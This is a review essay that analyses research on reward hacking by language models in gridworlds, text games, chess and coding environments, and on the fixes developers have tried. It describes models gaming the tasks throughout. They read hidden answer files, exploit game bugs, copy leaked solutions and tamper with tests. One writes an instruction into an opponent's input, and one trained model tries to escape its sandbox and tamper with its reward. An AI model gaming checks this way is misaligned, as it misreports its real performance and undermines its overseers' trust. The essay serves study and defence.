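In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rebuilt the gridworlds in text. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters in four of the environments. On each turn, the model read the grid as characters, wrote some reasoning and chose one of four directions. Episodes lasted at most 50 moves, and GRPO compared them in groups of four.

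The table shows the results for the two larger models in the environments where the observed and hidden rewards differ. The figures after training are approximate.

| Environment and reward | 7B before | 7B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race, observed | −24.2 | +22 | −35.2 | +22 |
| Boat Race, hidden | −23.1 | 0 | −28.7 | 0 |
| Absent Supervisor, observed | −50.0 | +25 | −62.5 | +40 |
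| Absent Supervisor, hidden | −56.0 | +10 | −62.5 | +25 |

(The 7B results for Absent Supervisor after training come from two of three seeds. The third run stalled.)

In Boat Race, both models learned the loop and came within about 3 points of the maximum observed reward. The smaller models also learned the loop. In Absent Supervisor, the hidden reward was also well below the observed reward after training at every model size.

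Çağatan and Zhao point out that training produced the gap, since the untrained models had no comparable one. However, the untrained models could barely play. A model scores −50 in Absent Supervisor by wandering for 50 moves without reaching the goal. Training also raised the hidden reward in all four comparisons, although in Boat Race this probably means only that the models stopped bumping into walls and sailing backwards. The observed reward rose much more than the hidden one, but the results don't support the paper's broader statement that training fails to improve hidden performance.

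The two rewards are the same in the other two environments. In Distributional Shift, the model must walk around lava to reach a goal. Untrained models scored between −52 and −60, and training succeeded at every size. The name refers to test maps on which the lava has moved, but it isn't clear whether the language models were tested on them. The untrained 1.5B and 14B models averaged exactly −52 with every seed, which is the score for walking two cells to the right into lava. One of the two shifted maps has no lava there, so at least the tests before training probably used the original map.

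In Island Navigation, most models learned to walk into the water, which ends the episode and loses fewer points than wandering for 50 moves. One 14B run found the goal and scored about +45, close to the maximum, but runs with the other seeds didn't.

### Did the models fail to explore?

Çağatan and Zhao blame the models' initial competence. A learner that moves at random eventually tries many routes, but a language model can read the grid and goes straight for the nearest reward, so the rollouts in a group use much the same strategy. GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that appears in the rollouts, so the model settles on the shortcut before it has ever tried the intended behaviour.

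This explanation fits Island Navigation well. The goal is worth 50 points, so a model that reached it even occasionally should learn to go there. It fits the other two environments less well.

In Boat Race, finding the laps wouldn't have been enough for the model to learn to prefer them. If one rollout in a group sailed laps and the other three used the loop equally efficiently, all four would have the same return and GRPO would give each an advantage of zero. Çağatan and Zhao list the maximum observed reward as about 50, which may be why they treat laps as the higher-reward strategy, but that maximum applies to the original 100-move episodes. With 50 moves, the maximum is 25 for both strategies. The model's initial behavior can still determine which strategy it learns, because training does little to make it switch.

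In Absent Supervisor, the possible scores show roughly what the 14B model learned:

| Strategy | Average observed reward | Average hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the detour | 41 | 41 |
| Always take the shortcut | 32 | 17 |
| Take the shortcut only when unsupervised | 44 | 29 |
| 14B model after training | about 40 | about 25 |

To average 40, the 14B model must have taken the safe detour in at least two-thirds of the supervised episodes. Even if it earned the full 47 in every unsupervised episode, it still needed an average of about 33 in the supervised ones. So it had found the safe route, but it took the shortcut in the unsupervised episodes because it earned 6 more points that way.

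Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap as narrower at 14B than at 7B, but by their approximate figures it is 15 points at both sizes. Any model that crosses the tile once in every unsupervised episode will have this gap, because it avoids a 30-point penalty in half of all episodes. The larger model played better overall but was no more likely than the smaller one to take the detour when unsupervised.

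The 2017 results also count against the explanation. A2C and Rainbow started with no knowledge of grids or goals, and Rainbow began by moving entirely at random, yet both ended up with the same exploits as the language models. Initial competence may speed up the discovery of an exploit, but it isn't necessary. The simpler explanation is that the observed reward is at least as high for the exploit as for the intended behaviour, as in the fifty-stick game.

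### Remedies that kept the same score

Çağatan and Zhao tried four changes to the training, mainly in Absent Supervisor:

- **Finer credit assignment.** GiGPO, a variant of GRPO, also compares the moves that different rollouts made from the same position. It gave the same results as GRPO in Absent Supervisor and Island Navigation.
- **Exploration prompts.** A new prompt asked the model to consider unvisited areas and whether the obvious move was really the best. The model explored more at first, then learned the same shortcut.
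- **Longer history.** The model saw its last ten moves instead of two, which might have helped it to notice that it was repeating itself. It didn't change the result.
- **Entropy bonus.** This adds a reward for keeping the model's choices varied. A small bonus had no effect on the exploits, and one ten times as large made the model's text incoherent.

Çağatan and Zhao take these failures as a sign that reward hacking resists standard fixes. But these fixes help a model earn more of the observed reward, and a model that maximised that reward in Absent Supervisor would still take the shortcut whenever it was unsupervised. Better exploration might have helped the smaller models learn the detour for supervised episodes, but it couldn't be expected to stop them taking the shortcut in unsupervised ones. The tests are more informative for Island Navigation, where exploration was the obstacle. Finer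 credit assignment failed there because the models almost never reached the goal, which left almost no successful moves to credit.

The experiments are also small. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. Çağatan and Zhao trained the 7B model with three seeds in each environment, but used three seeds for the 14B model only in Distributional Shift and Island Navigation. Because of the cost, they stopped the 14B model's Boat Race and Absent Supervisor runs after more than 100 training steps, before the runs had fully converged. Longer training might have changed the exact scores, but the observed reward would still have favoured the shortcut.

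### What the prompt left out

The prompts showed the grid, the model's symbol and the possible moves, but didn't mention laps, rewards or penalties. It seems unfair to say that a model hacked a task when nobody told it what the task was.

Leike and colleagues answered a version of this objection in 2017. They agreed that judging an agent by a reward it can't see may seem unfair, but they wanted agents to follow the spirit of an objective because designers will make mistakes. That answer is less convincing for language models, which can read what the designer wants. Çağatan and Zhao didn't tell the models what the designer wanted, partly because the models might recognise the published gridworlds and imitate safe behaviour. They also argue that nobody can list every safe action in advance. That is a good reason not to list every hazard, but they could have stated the goal of Boat Race in one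 sentence.

They tested the objection by adding the goal to the prompt for Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a much larger model that they didn't train on the gridworlds. Its average hidden reward in Boat Race rose from −9.06 to 21.96, less than half the maximum. A related reasoning model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, reached 48.42 without the goal in its prompt. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the missing goal isn't the main cause of the gap.

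However, the model that was given the goal averaged only 6.82 observed reward, when the loop would have earned 25. A reward hacker would have a high observed reward and a low hidden one. This model's observed reward was not high and its hidden reward was not close to the maximum, so it was probably trying to sail laps and doing it badly. The test shows that stating the goal helps a great deal. It doesn't show whether a model given the goal would still drift towards the loop during training, because none of the trained models had the goal in their prompts.

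The reasoning model's success shows that a capable model can sometimes infer the goal from the arrows. But a high hidden reward doesn't always mean the model understood the goal. The same model earned nearly the maximum hidden reward in another gridworld, where the agent should accept being switched off, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile that switches it off for an item to collect.

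### When the exploit takes more effort

The loop in Boat Race is two ordinary moves, so a model can easily find it by chance. Cheating takes a more unusual step in *Countdown-Code*, a one-turn number puzzle. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models two files, one for the solution and one containing the test. The observed reward depends on whether the test passes, so a model can earn it by finding the right expression, changing the target number, or rewriting the test so that it always passes. The hidden reward checks the expression against the original puzzle.

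Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with GRPO, and only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the actual puzzle, even though cheating would have earned the same reward. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, reports a similar result on coding tasks. Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit flawed tests very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

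The idea that a model learns what it samples first fits these results well. Most of these models rarely tried to cheat, so training had little cheating to reinforce. Khalifa and colleagues then had the models imitate about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2% were cheats, before reinforcement learning. Several previously honest models now learned to cheat within 100 training steps, and Qwen2.5-7B eventually cheated on 96% of problems. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly cheated.

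The researchers deliberately followed the common practice of keeping every solution that passed the test, so the examples included cheats. Checking each expression against the original puzzle would have removed the cheats.

### Adding information about the intended behaviour

Two other experiments gave the model information that the flawed score lacked, and both had some success.

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on versions of five of the original gridworlds. The models' weights stayed fixed, but after every three episodes each model reviewed what had happened and rewrote a set of rules in its own prompt. Each model received the observed reward and, for each dangerous move, a warning that Gallego derived from the hidden reward. In a box-pushing puzzle, both models usually gave up 2 points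 of observed reward to avoid trapping the box in a corner. Neither learned to do this without the warnings.

The results for Absent Supervisor were mixed. Gallego's text reports that both models earned a hidden reward of 41, the score for always taking the detour, but the results table lists a median of only 25 for Claude. Gemini reached 41 even without warnings.

In Boat Race, Claude sailed laps from the start. When it revised its rules using the observed reward alone, its median hidden reward over three seeds fell from 20 to −10. The observed reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so the revised rules were simply a worse strategy, although Gallego calls this reward hacking.

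Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, changed the training reward instead. They trained a second network, the *discriminator*, to distinguish example solutions from the model's own. The model's reward was the test result multiplied by the discriminator's estimate of how likely the solution was to be one of the examples. A solution that passed the test by cheating therefore earned little if it didn't resemble the examples. On Countdown-Code, this raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% with very little cheating, while training on the test result alone led to cheating.

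OpenAI suggested learning from demonstrations as a remedy in 2016, since nearly anyone steering the CoastRunners boat would try to finish the race. The method needs examples of honest play, and the model might eventually learn to exploit errors in the discriminator, which is itself trained. Damani and colleagues tried the method only on one-turn tasks, so it remains untested on games like Boat Race, where each move in the loop looks normal and only the repetition reveals the exploit.

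## Tests that leave an exploit within a model's reach

Researchers can also study reward hacking without training a model. They give a finished model a game to win, leave a shortcut open and count how often the model takes it. Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research ran the best-known test of this kind, in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025). Models played chess against Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any person. Some reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, altered the game instead of playing it.

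Such a test measures how likely a model is to take a particular shortcut in a particular setting. It doesn't show where that tendency came from. These models had been through many kinds of training before the tests, so a high rate of cheating at chess isn't evidence that training on games caused it.

The test also has to run a real game. *Winning at All Cost* (2025) only described a tic-tac-toe program and its files in a prompt and asked models what they would do. Such a test is easy to build, but models don't always do what they say they would. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut in 200 written dilemmas but cheated in 86% of its attempts at coding tasks that had no honest solution.

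### Four shortcuts planted in text games

Palisade used a language model to judge whether its players had cheated. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) presents a test in which a program can detect cheating. The test, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, adds a mock file system to games from the TextArena collection. The model can list, read and move files without using up a turn. The researchers planted the shortcuts themselves, so they know which actions to count as cheating.

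In Wordle, one of the files contains the secret word. The game also has a bug, which the model can discover by reading the source code. The game accepts guesses shorter than five letters and fills in the missing letters correctly, so guessing only "A" reveals the last four letters of the word. In Tower of Hanoi, the bug lets the player put a larger disk on a smaller one.

The two-player games have one file with both players' private instructions and another whose contents the harness adds to everything the opponent reads. Gemini 3.1 Pro used both files in a game about splitting two dollars. Once, it read that its opponent needed only 50 cents and offered exactly that. Another time, it decided to write an instruction into the second file telling the opponent to accept any offer, even nothing.

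Twelve models played 21 games. Each model played every game in five series of three playthroughs and could remember the earlier playthroughs in a series. A series counted as hacked if the model took a shortcut in any of the three, so the rates per playthrough would be lower.

| Shortcut | What counts as a hack | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | Reading the file | 12.7% | 0% to 56.3% |
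| Bug in the game's code | Making a move that uses the bug | 34.8% | 8% to 50% |
| Opponent's instructions | Reading the file | 17.5% | 0% to 60% |
| Opponent's input | Writing to the file | 3.8% | 0% to 31.4% |

The overall average was 17.2%, and averages for individual models ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's rate for one shortcut was a poor predictor of its rate for another. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro used the code bugs least but tampered with its opponent's input most.

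The ranking of the models is also uncertain, because only five games had a code bug, which gives 25 series per model. GPT-5.4's rate of 28% on the bugs is seven of those 25 series, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 49%.

### Cheating or a mistake

Some of the 34.8% is probably accidental. Language models often make illegal moves. A normal Tower of Hanoi program would reject a large disk placed on a small one, but the buggy version accepts the move and records a hack, even if the model had only lost track of the disks. In Minesweeper, a model triggers the bug by uncovering the same square twice, which is also an easy mistake.

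GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma-4-31B never opened a hidden solution, but they triggered a bug in 40% and 36% of their series, respectively. This is consistent with the models triggering bugs by accident, but it could also mean that they treat exploiting a loophole in the rules as more acceptable than taking a hidden solution.

Other cases were clearly deliberate. In Tower of Hanoi, o3 wrote "I can cheat by making direct moves, ignoring the rules temporarily." Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the same bug in the source code and wrote that it would use the bug to finish in far fewer moves. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that their program can't always tell which cases are deliberate, and that a model may open a file out of curiosity.

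### Harder games bring more cheating

In a separate experiment, Roth and colleagues varied the difficulty of three games for five of the models. They cut the guesses allowed in Wordle from six to two, raised the disks in Tower of Hanoi from three to seven, and shuffled the 15-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle, with 50 random moves instead of five. Hacking rose with difficulty for most models and games.

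Accidents could explain part of this in Tower of Hanoi, where seven disks take at least 127 moves. A model that misplaces a disk on 1% of its moves would trigger the bug in about 72% of seven-disk games, but in only 7% of three-disk games. Wordle is better evidence because its harder versions allow fewer guesses, which leaves fewer chances to trigger the bug by accident. In one game with two guesses, a model read the source code, worked out the short-word trick and then opened the file containing the answer.

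Gerson and Aditya tested a related idea, that models are more likely to cheat when the honest option loses them more points. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro played tic-tac-toe on a 6×6 board against a perfect opponent, scoring 10 points for a win and −1 for a draw or loss. The models could ask for a hint in exchange for points, and the researchers varied the deduction. When the deduction was small, the models tended to ask for hints, and as it grew, they cheated instead. At 11 points, a win with one hint scores the same as a loss, and the models almost never asked for one. The same pattern appeared in chess.

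Their measure is the share of hints among all games with either a hint or a cheat, so it would change if the models stopped buying hints, even if they didn't cheat more often. Their practice-game experiment avoids this problem by measuring the cheating rate itself. o3 and GPT-5 cheated more at tic-tac-toe after losing a practice game than after winning one. Simply telling o3 that it had lost a practice game made little difference.

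The pattern also appears outside games. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on file and code tasks, such as cleaning data and searching logs. Each task had a standard version and a harder one with the same shortcuts. All 13 models cheated more on the harder versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate, for example, rose from 0% to 1.8%, and o3's from 11.8% to 19.6%.

Thaman attributes this to shortcuts becoming more attractive when honest work is harder. But the harder tasks also took longer: an honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. If o3 had the same chance of cheating on every call, the extra calls alone would have raised its rate to about 21%. The increase is harder to explain this way for models that rarely cheated on the standard tasks. GPT-4o's rate rose from 0.9% to 4.1%, but the extra calls would have raised it to only about 1.7%.

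### The conflict with raising the difficulty

These results complicate curriculum design, because the harder games that keep a model learning also give it more reason to cheat. Training could amplify the effect. Suppose cheating always wins and honest play wins with probability p. The average return from cheating then exceeds that from honest play by 1 − p. When the model can win 90% of its games honestly, cheating gains it only 0.1. At 25%, the success rate that Cai and colleagues' selection rule favours, cheating gains it 0.75. The model would therefore try cheating more often in hard games, and each successful attempt would be reinforced more strongly relative to honest play.

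An adaptive curriculum might strengthen the incentive to cheat. RLVE raises the difficulty when accuracy reaches 90%, and it would count wins by cheating as correct answers. The game would then get harder, honest play would win less often, and cheating would have a bigger advantage. The model could reach the highest level without having learned to play at that level.

Nobody has shown this in a game with adjustable difficulty. Roth and colleagues tested finished models, and their hardest settings are much harder than a good curriculum would use. A good curriculum keeps a fair chance of an honest win, but few players can find a Wordle word in two guesses. The risk is greatest when the difficulty rises too far, so a designer needs to look for exploits again after each increase.

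### Is it cheating to open a file?

In the prompt for their single-player games, Roth and colleagues tell the model that it has access to the user's file system and should use the file tools. They don't tell it that any file is off limits, and they promise a reward for winning and punishment for losing. A person given these instructions might reasonably think that looking around was part of the game. In the two-player games, the prompt even mentions summaries of past matches in the folder that contains the leaked instructions.

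This objection is strong for reading files but weaker for the code bugs. The Wordle bug works only with words shorter than the five letters the rules require. Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the two exploits differently in one game, rejecting the short-word trick because it broke the rules but then searching for where the program stored the secret word.

Roth and colleagues tested the objection by changing the prompt. One version only asked the model to win, another also told it to follow the rules, and the strictest told it to play fairly and avoid hacks or unintended behaviour. Hacking fell at each step for all five models but didn't stop, so unclear instructions probably caused some of the original hacking. The hacking that remained under the strictest prompt is harder to interpret, because both the hidden solution and the code bug were available and the results don't separate them. Some of it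 may have come from models that obeyed the ban but misplaced a disk.

Telling the models that they would be replaced if they lost had little effect on how much most of them cheated, but Claude and Gemini cheated less.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the ambiguity. In its chess and Go tasks, the model starts from a favourable position in a tournament that the prompt describes as a test of the model's own playing ability. A configuration file contains the address of an engine that can rank moves. Reading the file doesn't count as cheating, but asking the engine for help or editing the game's files does.

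Even under this stricter definition, some recent models cheated in most of their board games. Grok 4.7 cheated in 100%, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 93% and GPT-6 Sol in 82%. GPT-6 Astra cheated in 25%, Claude Fable 5.1 in 2%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in none. But DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in all of its creative-writing tasks, so not cheating at board games is weak evidence that a model won't cheat at other tasks.

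A small change in a prompt's wording can also greatly change how often a model cheats. Phan and colleagues repeated another group's chess test, in which the prompt said the test measured the ability to beat the best chess algorithms. GPT-6 Astra cheated in 90% of games and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30%. When one sentence of the prompt was changed to describe a test of chess ability "with other players", the rates fell to 15% and 0%. Each rate is based on 20 games.

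Phan and colleagues argue that the original wording sets an impossible task and doesn't make clear what the tester wants. The new wording also makes the opponent sound weaker, so the drop might equally be another case of models cheating less when winning seems possible. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Either way, a rate of 90% depends on the wording and isn't a fixed property of the model.

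Explicit bans on cheating worked much better on some models than on others. When the chess prompt included "Don't cheat!", Astra and Fable never asked the engine for help, but Gemini 3.8 Flash still cheated in 87% of games. Results were also mixed in *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. A rule against using the shortcuts reduced cheating only from 60.2% to 54.0% overall. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24 percentage points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated slightly more.

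Unclear instructions explain some of the cheating, and perhaps most of it for some models, but they can't explain why a model keeps consulting an engine after the prompt has told it not to cheat.

### Cheating again

Roth and colleagues also had three models play Wordle in series of ten games, where the only shortcut was to use the hidden solution. The models often played several games before finding it. Once they had used it, they almost always used it again, a pattern the researchers call addictive.

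A simpler explanation is that once a model has found the answer file, it can look in the same place in the next game, so cheating takes less effort. The series with a first hack are also the ones in which the model was already more likely to cheat, so a high rate afterwards doesn't show that the first hack caused the others.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) makes a better comparison, between agents that saw a record of an accepted cheat on their first problem and agents that saw an empty record. Both groups then got a new problem with an empty record, in the same conversation. On this problem, 70% of the first group cheated, compared with 32% of the second. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Seeing a cheat succeed therefore seems to encourage more cheating, but mainly while the model can still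 see the conversation in which it happened. A tester who lets a model remember earlier games will probably record more cheating than one who clears its memory between games.

### Did reinforcement learning cause it?

To find out where a model's tendency to take shortcuts came from, researchers need to compare models that differ only in their training. Thaman's benchmark comes close by comparing two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. After that initial training, DeepSeek-V3 learned mainly from examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, and R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four kinds of task.

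None of those tasks is a game, and R1-Zero was trained on mathematics and code. The result is still relevant because the reward in a game also comes from a program, which checks who won. But the two models differ in all the training that followed their initial training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, calls the result suggestive evidence about one model family and recommends quoting the actual rates alongside any multiplier. The rates are useful here because "23 times as much cheating" doesn't show that R1-Zero took no shortcut in 86% of cases.

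*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Its eight settings include customer service, sales and coding, but again no games. Exploitation increased in every pair, by 32% to 170% of its earlier rate. On average, it rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training was on code.

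Some of that increase reflects greater ability. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough into a task to exploit it. A model that can't operate the file tools will look honest in this kind of test, even if it would exploit the task with more skill.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a high hack rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts on Thaman's standard tasks, although their training also included reinforcement learning. Together, these comparisons make it likely that training on program-checked rewards can increase cheating, at least when the rest of the training does little to discourage it. No one has tested in this way whether training on games has the same effect. A direct test would compare a model's hack rate before and after game training, using games and shortcuts it hadn't practised.

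### Taking the shortcut away

Roth and colleagues hid the Wordle solution in six ways, from a file whose location the prompt revealed to an encrypted file in a crowded set of folders. The harder the solution was to find, the less often the models cheated by reading it. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 always read the file when the prompt told them where it was, and never read it otherwise. In the harder versions, they may have left it unread more because they didn't search for it than because they were reluctant to cheat.

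Removing the shortcut is more reliable. Thaman restricted which files the models could reach, protected the grading code and added checks on intermediate steps. Across all models, exploitation fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed correctly hardly changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). In one of the original tasks, o3 had copied precomputed answers from a folder it found, but it solved the task honestly once the folder was gone.

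A game designer can run the engine on a separate server, out of reach of the model's file tools. This would keep the model from accessing the hidden solution and the opponent's instructions, but it could still exploit the bug in Tower of Hanoi with an ordinary move. Finding that kind of flaw requires testing the rules, for example by comparing two independent versions of the game, as GameSmith does.

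## Reward hacking in working training runs, and the repairs made

Developers training models for practical use report exploits that nobody planned, unlike researchers who plant a shortcut in a game and know what to look for. But these developers rarely repeat an expensive run with only one thing changed, they can't say how many exploits they missed, and they choose what to publish. Few of their reports involve language models that play games.

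### Games that looked good but didn't work

*CogEvol* (2026) describes one case in detail. The company CogEvol and Tsinghua University trained models with 4 and 27 billion parameters to write slides and interactive web pages for teaching, including simulations, diagrams and small games. The models wrote games but didn't play them, and each task took one turn.

The models first learned from examples and then trained with GRPO. At first, AI judges set the reward for an interactive page by rating its appearance and content from screenshots. The reward did not test whether the page responded to a click. Games were the weakest type of page, so the developers made them a third of the training batch for the 4B model, but that model's game score then fell by 12.1 points.

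The developers added a test of play to the reward and retrained the model from the same checkpoint, with the same data and schedule. This time its game score rose by 5.8 points. They also used the new reward to rescore a 27B model trained on the old one. The quality of its games fell by 9.7 points under the old scoring, but by 36 points under the new scoring.

| Model and training reward | Game score before | Game score after |
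|---|---|---|
| 4B, screenshots only | 48.0 | 37.3 |
| 4B, with a test of play | 48.0 | 54.5 |
| 27B, screenshots only | 54.6 | 18.8 |
| 27B, with a test of play | 54.6 | 57.6 |

(All scores in the table use the new reward. For the 4B model they imply changes of −10.7 and +6.5, slightly different from the changes the developers report.)

A 36-point fall is about what would result if two-thirds of the 60 test games failed completely and the rest scored as before. The 27B model's average over all 500 test pages fell by less than a point, from 60.5 to 59.6, because its other pages had improved, so a developer who looked only at that average would have missed the problem.

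### How the repaired reward works

The new reward includes a program that operates each page in a browser. The program first presses anything that looks like a start button, then takes screenshots for the judges. It leaves the page alone for a fixed time and records whatever the page draws by itself. Then it tries the buttons, sliders and other controls, and counts a response only when the page produces a kind of drawing that it didn't produce by itself. An earlier version compared the page's text and layout before and after each action, so a simulation with a running clock seemed to respond even if its controls did nothing.

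The reward is 1 minus a weighted average of the page's defects. Visual quality has a weight of 0.4, content 0.3, responsiveness 0.3, and two checks on smaller screens 0.1 each. These weights add up to 1.2, so a page that didn't respond to input but was otherwise perfect would still score 1 − 0.3/1.2 = 0.75. The developers therefore give zero to a page if none of the controls they can test works, if a simulation stays blank after starting, or if a game's only testable control does nothing.

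The two 4B runs isolate the effect of the reward change better than most reports from working runs do. But the developers report only one run with each reward, and they measured success with the new reward, which favours the model trained on it. Human testers found 6 of 24 pages unusable before the repair and 3 of 30 after it, and all eight games in the second group were playable when opened. But the prompts differed between the two rounds, and a difference this small could be due to chance.

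Better evidence that the new rule identifies bad pages comes from a person who rated 128 pages without seeing their scores. The 18 pages that the rule had given zero averaged only 0.32 out of 5 in these ratings.

The old score for the 27B model's games also fell, which is unusual for reward hacking, since a model that exploits a score should raise it. The model may have neglected games because it could gain more reward from other pages. The 4B comparison shows that the lack of a play test mattered, but it doesn't show that the model gained anything by making games unplayable.

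The slides give a clearer example of an exploit. The reward included rules about chart layout, and the model began imitating charts with styled text, which those rules didn't cover. The developers added a penalty for fake charts.

### Copied solutions in coding environments

In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models with 27 billion parameters on office work, terminal commands and programming, but not games. In one environment, CodeWorld, the model adds features to an existing program and gets a reward only if all the required tests pass. Copies of the finished code remained in places such as build folders, package archives and caches. In one early run, the model exploited these copies in 12.33% of its CodeWorld attempts and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward.

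By these figures, honest solutions earned a reward in at most about 16% of attempts. CodeWorld was a hard environment, since another model had failed all eight attempts on 83% of the tasks. The copying therefore fits the pattern in tests of finished models, which cheat more when honest success is rare.

Copying can also distort a curriculum, as cheating could with RLVE. Zhang and colleagues prioritize coding tasks that the model has recently solved about a quarter of the time, so the model would get extra practice on a task it sometimes solves by copying.

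The researchers removed the leaks they had identified, including Git history (the record of a program's earlier and later versions). They also restored protected test files before scoring, so the model couldn't pass by changing the tests. They don't report a rate of copying afterward, so it's unclear how well these repairs worked.

The office tasks failed differently, because the language model that did part of the grading hardly penalised malformed tool calls. One attempt got full marks even though the environment had rejected its calls 90 times. Two training steps later, all 256 office attempts contained rejected calls, and the rewards collapsed.

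The researchers returned to an earlier checkpoint three times. They first deducted 0.1 for each malformed call, then also shortened the attempts, but training collapsed again after each change. The third time, they also ended an attempt with zero reward at its first malformed call, and training stayed stable for the next 100 steps. Because they had kept the earlier changes, the last change might not have been enough on its own.

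Leaked solutions may be common in coding environments. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) says that two-thirds of the training environments Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model had leaks in their Git logs. The claim is secondhand, takes up one sentence in a proposal for an auditing service, and doesn't show that a model used the leaks during training.

### Anthropic's rollback

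Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company rolled back three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even in tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It had also been adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company doesn't mention any games.

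Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments that had rewarded them. If Anthropic had only changed the environments, the habits would no longer have been rewarded, but the model might have kept them. Rolling back removes the habits, but only if a checkpoint without them still exists when someone notices the problem.

In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems during that time and returned those to training only after fixing them. That figure includes broken tasks and configuration errors, so it isn't a rate of reward hacking. Anthropic also admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

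To test the effect of such environments, the company trained another model on 80 real ones that it knew to be hackable. In simulated tests, this model tried to break out of its sandbox (the isolated system it runs in) and tampered with its own reward. It had misbehaved less before this training. Because all 80 environments were flawed, the result provides little evidence about the effect of a few bad ones in a large mix. In a later assessment, Anthropic writes that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

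### Unplanned exploits in games

The best-documented unplanned exploits in games come from agents that were not language models. *AI Finds A Way* collects 26 stories from machine learning, 16 of them newly documented accounts from the researchers involved.

| Game | What the agents did | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| NetHack | Stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points | None described |
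| StarCraft II battles | Let enemy shields recover, then earned points by damaging them again | Researchers patched the exploit |
| StarCraft II battles | Left the area where they had control, so the game's own AI took over and fought for them | New boundary rules kept the game's AI out |
| Pokémon Red | Watched moving water and flowers to collect a reward for seeing new screens | A higher threshold for what counted as new |
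| Hide-and-seek | Hid behind a wall and carried it away from the seekers forever | Walls around the play area and a penalty for leaving it |

Only NetHack is fully turn-based, although Pokémon has turn-based combat. The repairs didn't always end the reward hacking. After researchers enclosed the hide-and-seek play area, the agents learned to ride on boxes and to push ramps out through the walls.

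In StarCraft, the rewards rose when the game's AI took over, and the researchers thought training was going well until they watched the battles. The collection consists of surprising stories, so it can't show how often such exploits happen.

PAIRED sets its own difficulty by training a level designer to make levels on which one agent does well and another does badly, since such levels should be difficult but possible. In a robotics version, the designer appeared to distinguish between the agents, and it made the task easier for one and harder for the other. This widened the gap in their scores without producing useful training levels.

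### Predicting when hacking will take over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict reward hacking before a run begins. They trained small Qwen3 models on one-turn programming problems with known loopholes, as a controlled study rather than a working run. In one version, the model could write its own test and get full reward for passing it.

For each problem, their simulator tracks the probabilities that the model solves it correctly, hacks it, or does neither. At each simulated training step, it draws a batch of answers from these probabilities and compares their rewards, as GRPO would. It then adjusts the probabilities, including those for problems outside the batch, because a model that learns to hack one problem can become more likely to hack others. The researchers set the strength of these effects using a few real runs. Repeating the simulation gives a range of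 predictions for the *onset*, the first step at which at least half of the answers are hacks.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6B model, then used it to predict the median onset for eight ways of training a 4B model, with an error of 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of each way had an error of 23.5%, probably because repeated runs vary so much.

The model's initial rate of hacking didn't determine when hacking took over. Using more rollouts per problem reduces saturation, but it can also make hacking take over sooner, because the model is more likely to find a rare hack. If the model hacks 1% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts has a 15% chance of including a hack, while a group of 64 has a 47% chance.

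Training on easy problems first also led to earlier hacking than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard problems come late in training, when there are few correct answers to compete with the hacks. They didn't test a curriculum that adapts to the model, but their result suggests that raising the difficulty as training goes on may carry a similar risk.

The researchers also used the simulator to choose four problem orders, which delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders. One of the standard orders deliberately put the problems most prone to hacking early, so the average probably overstates the benefit over a random order.

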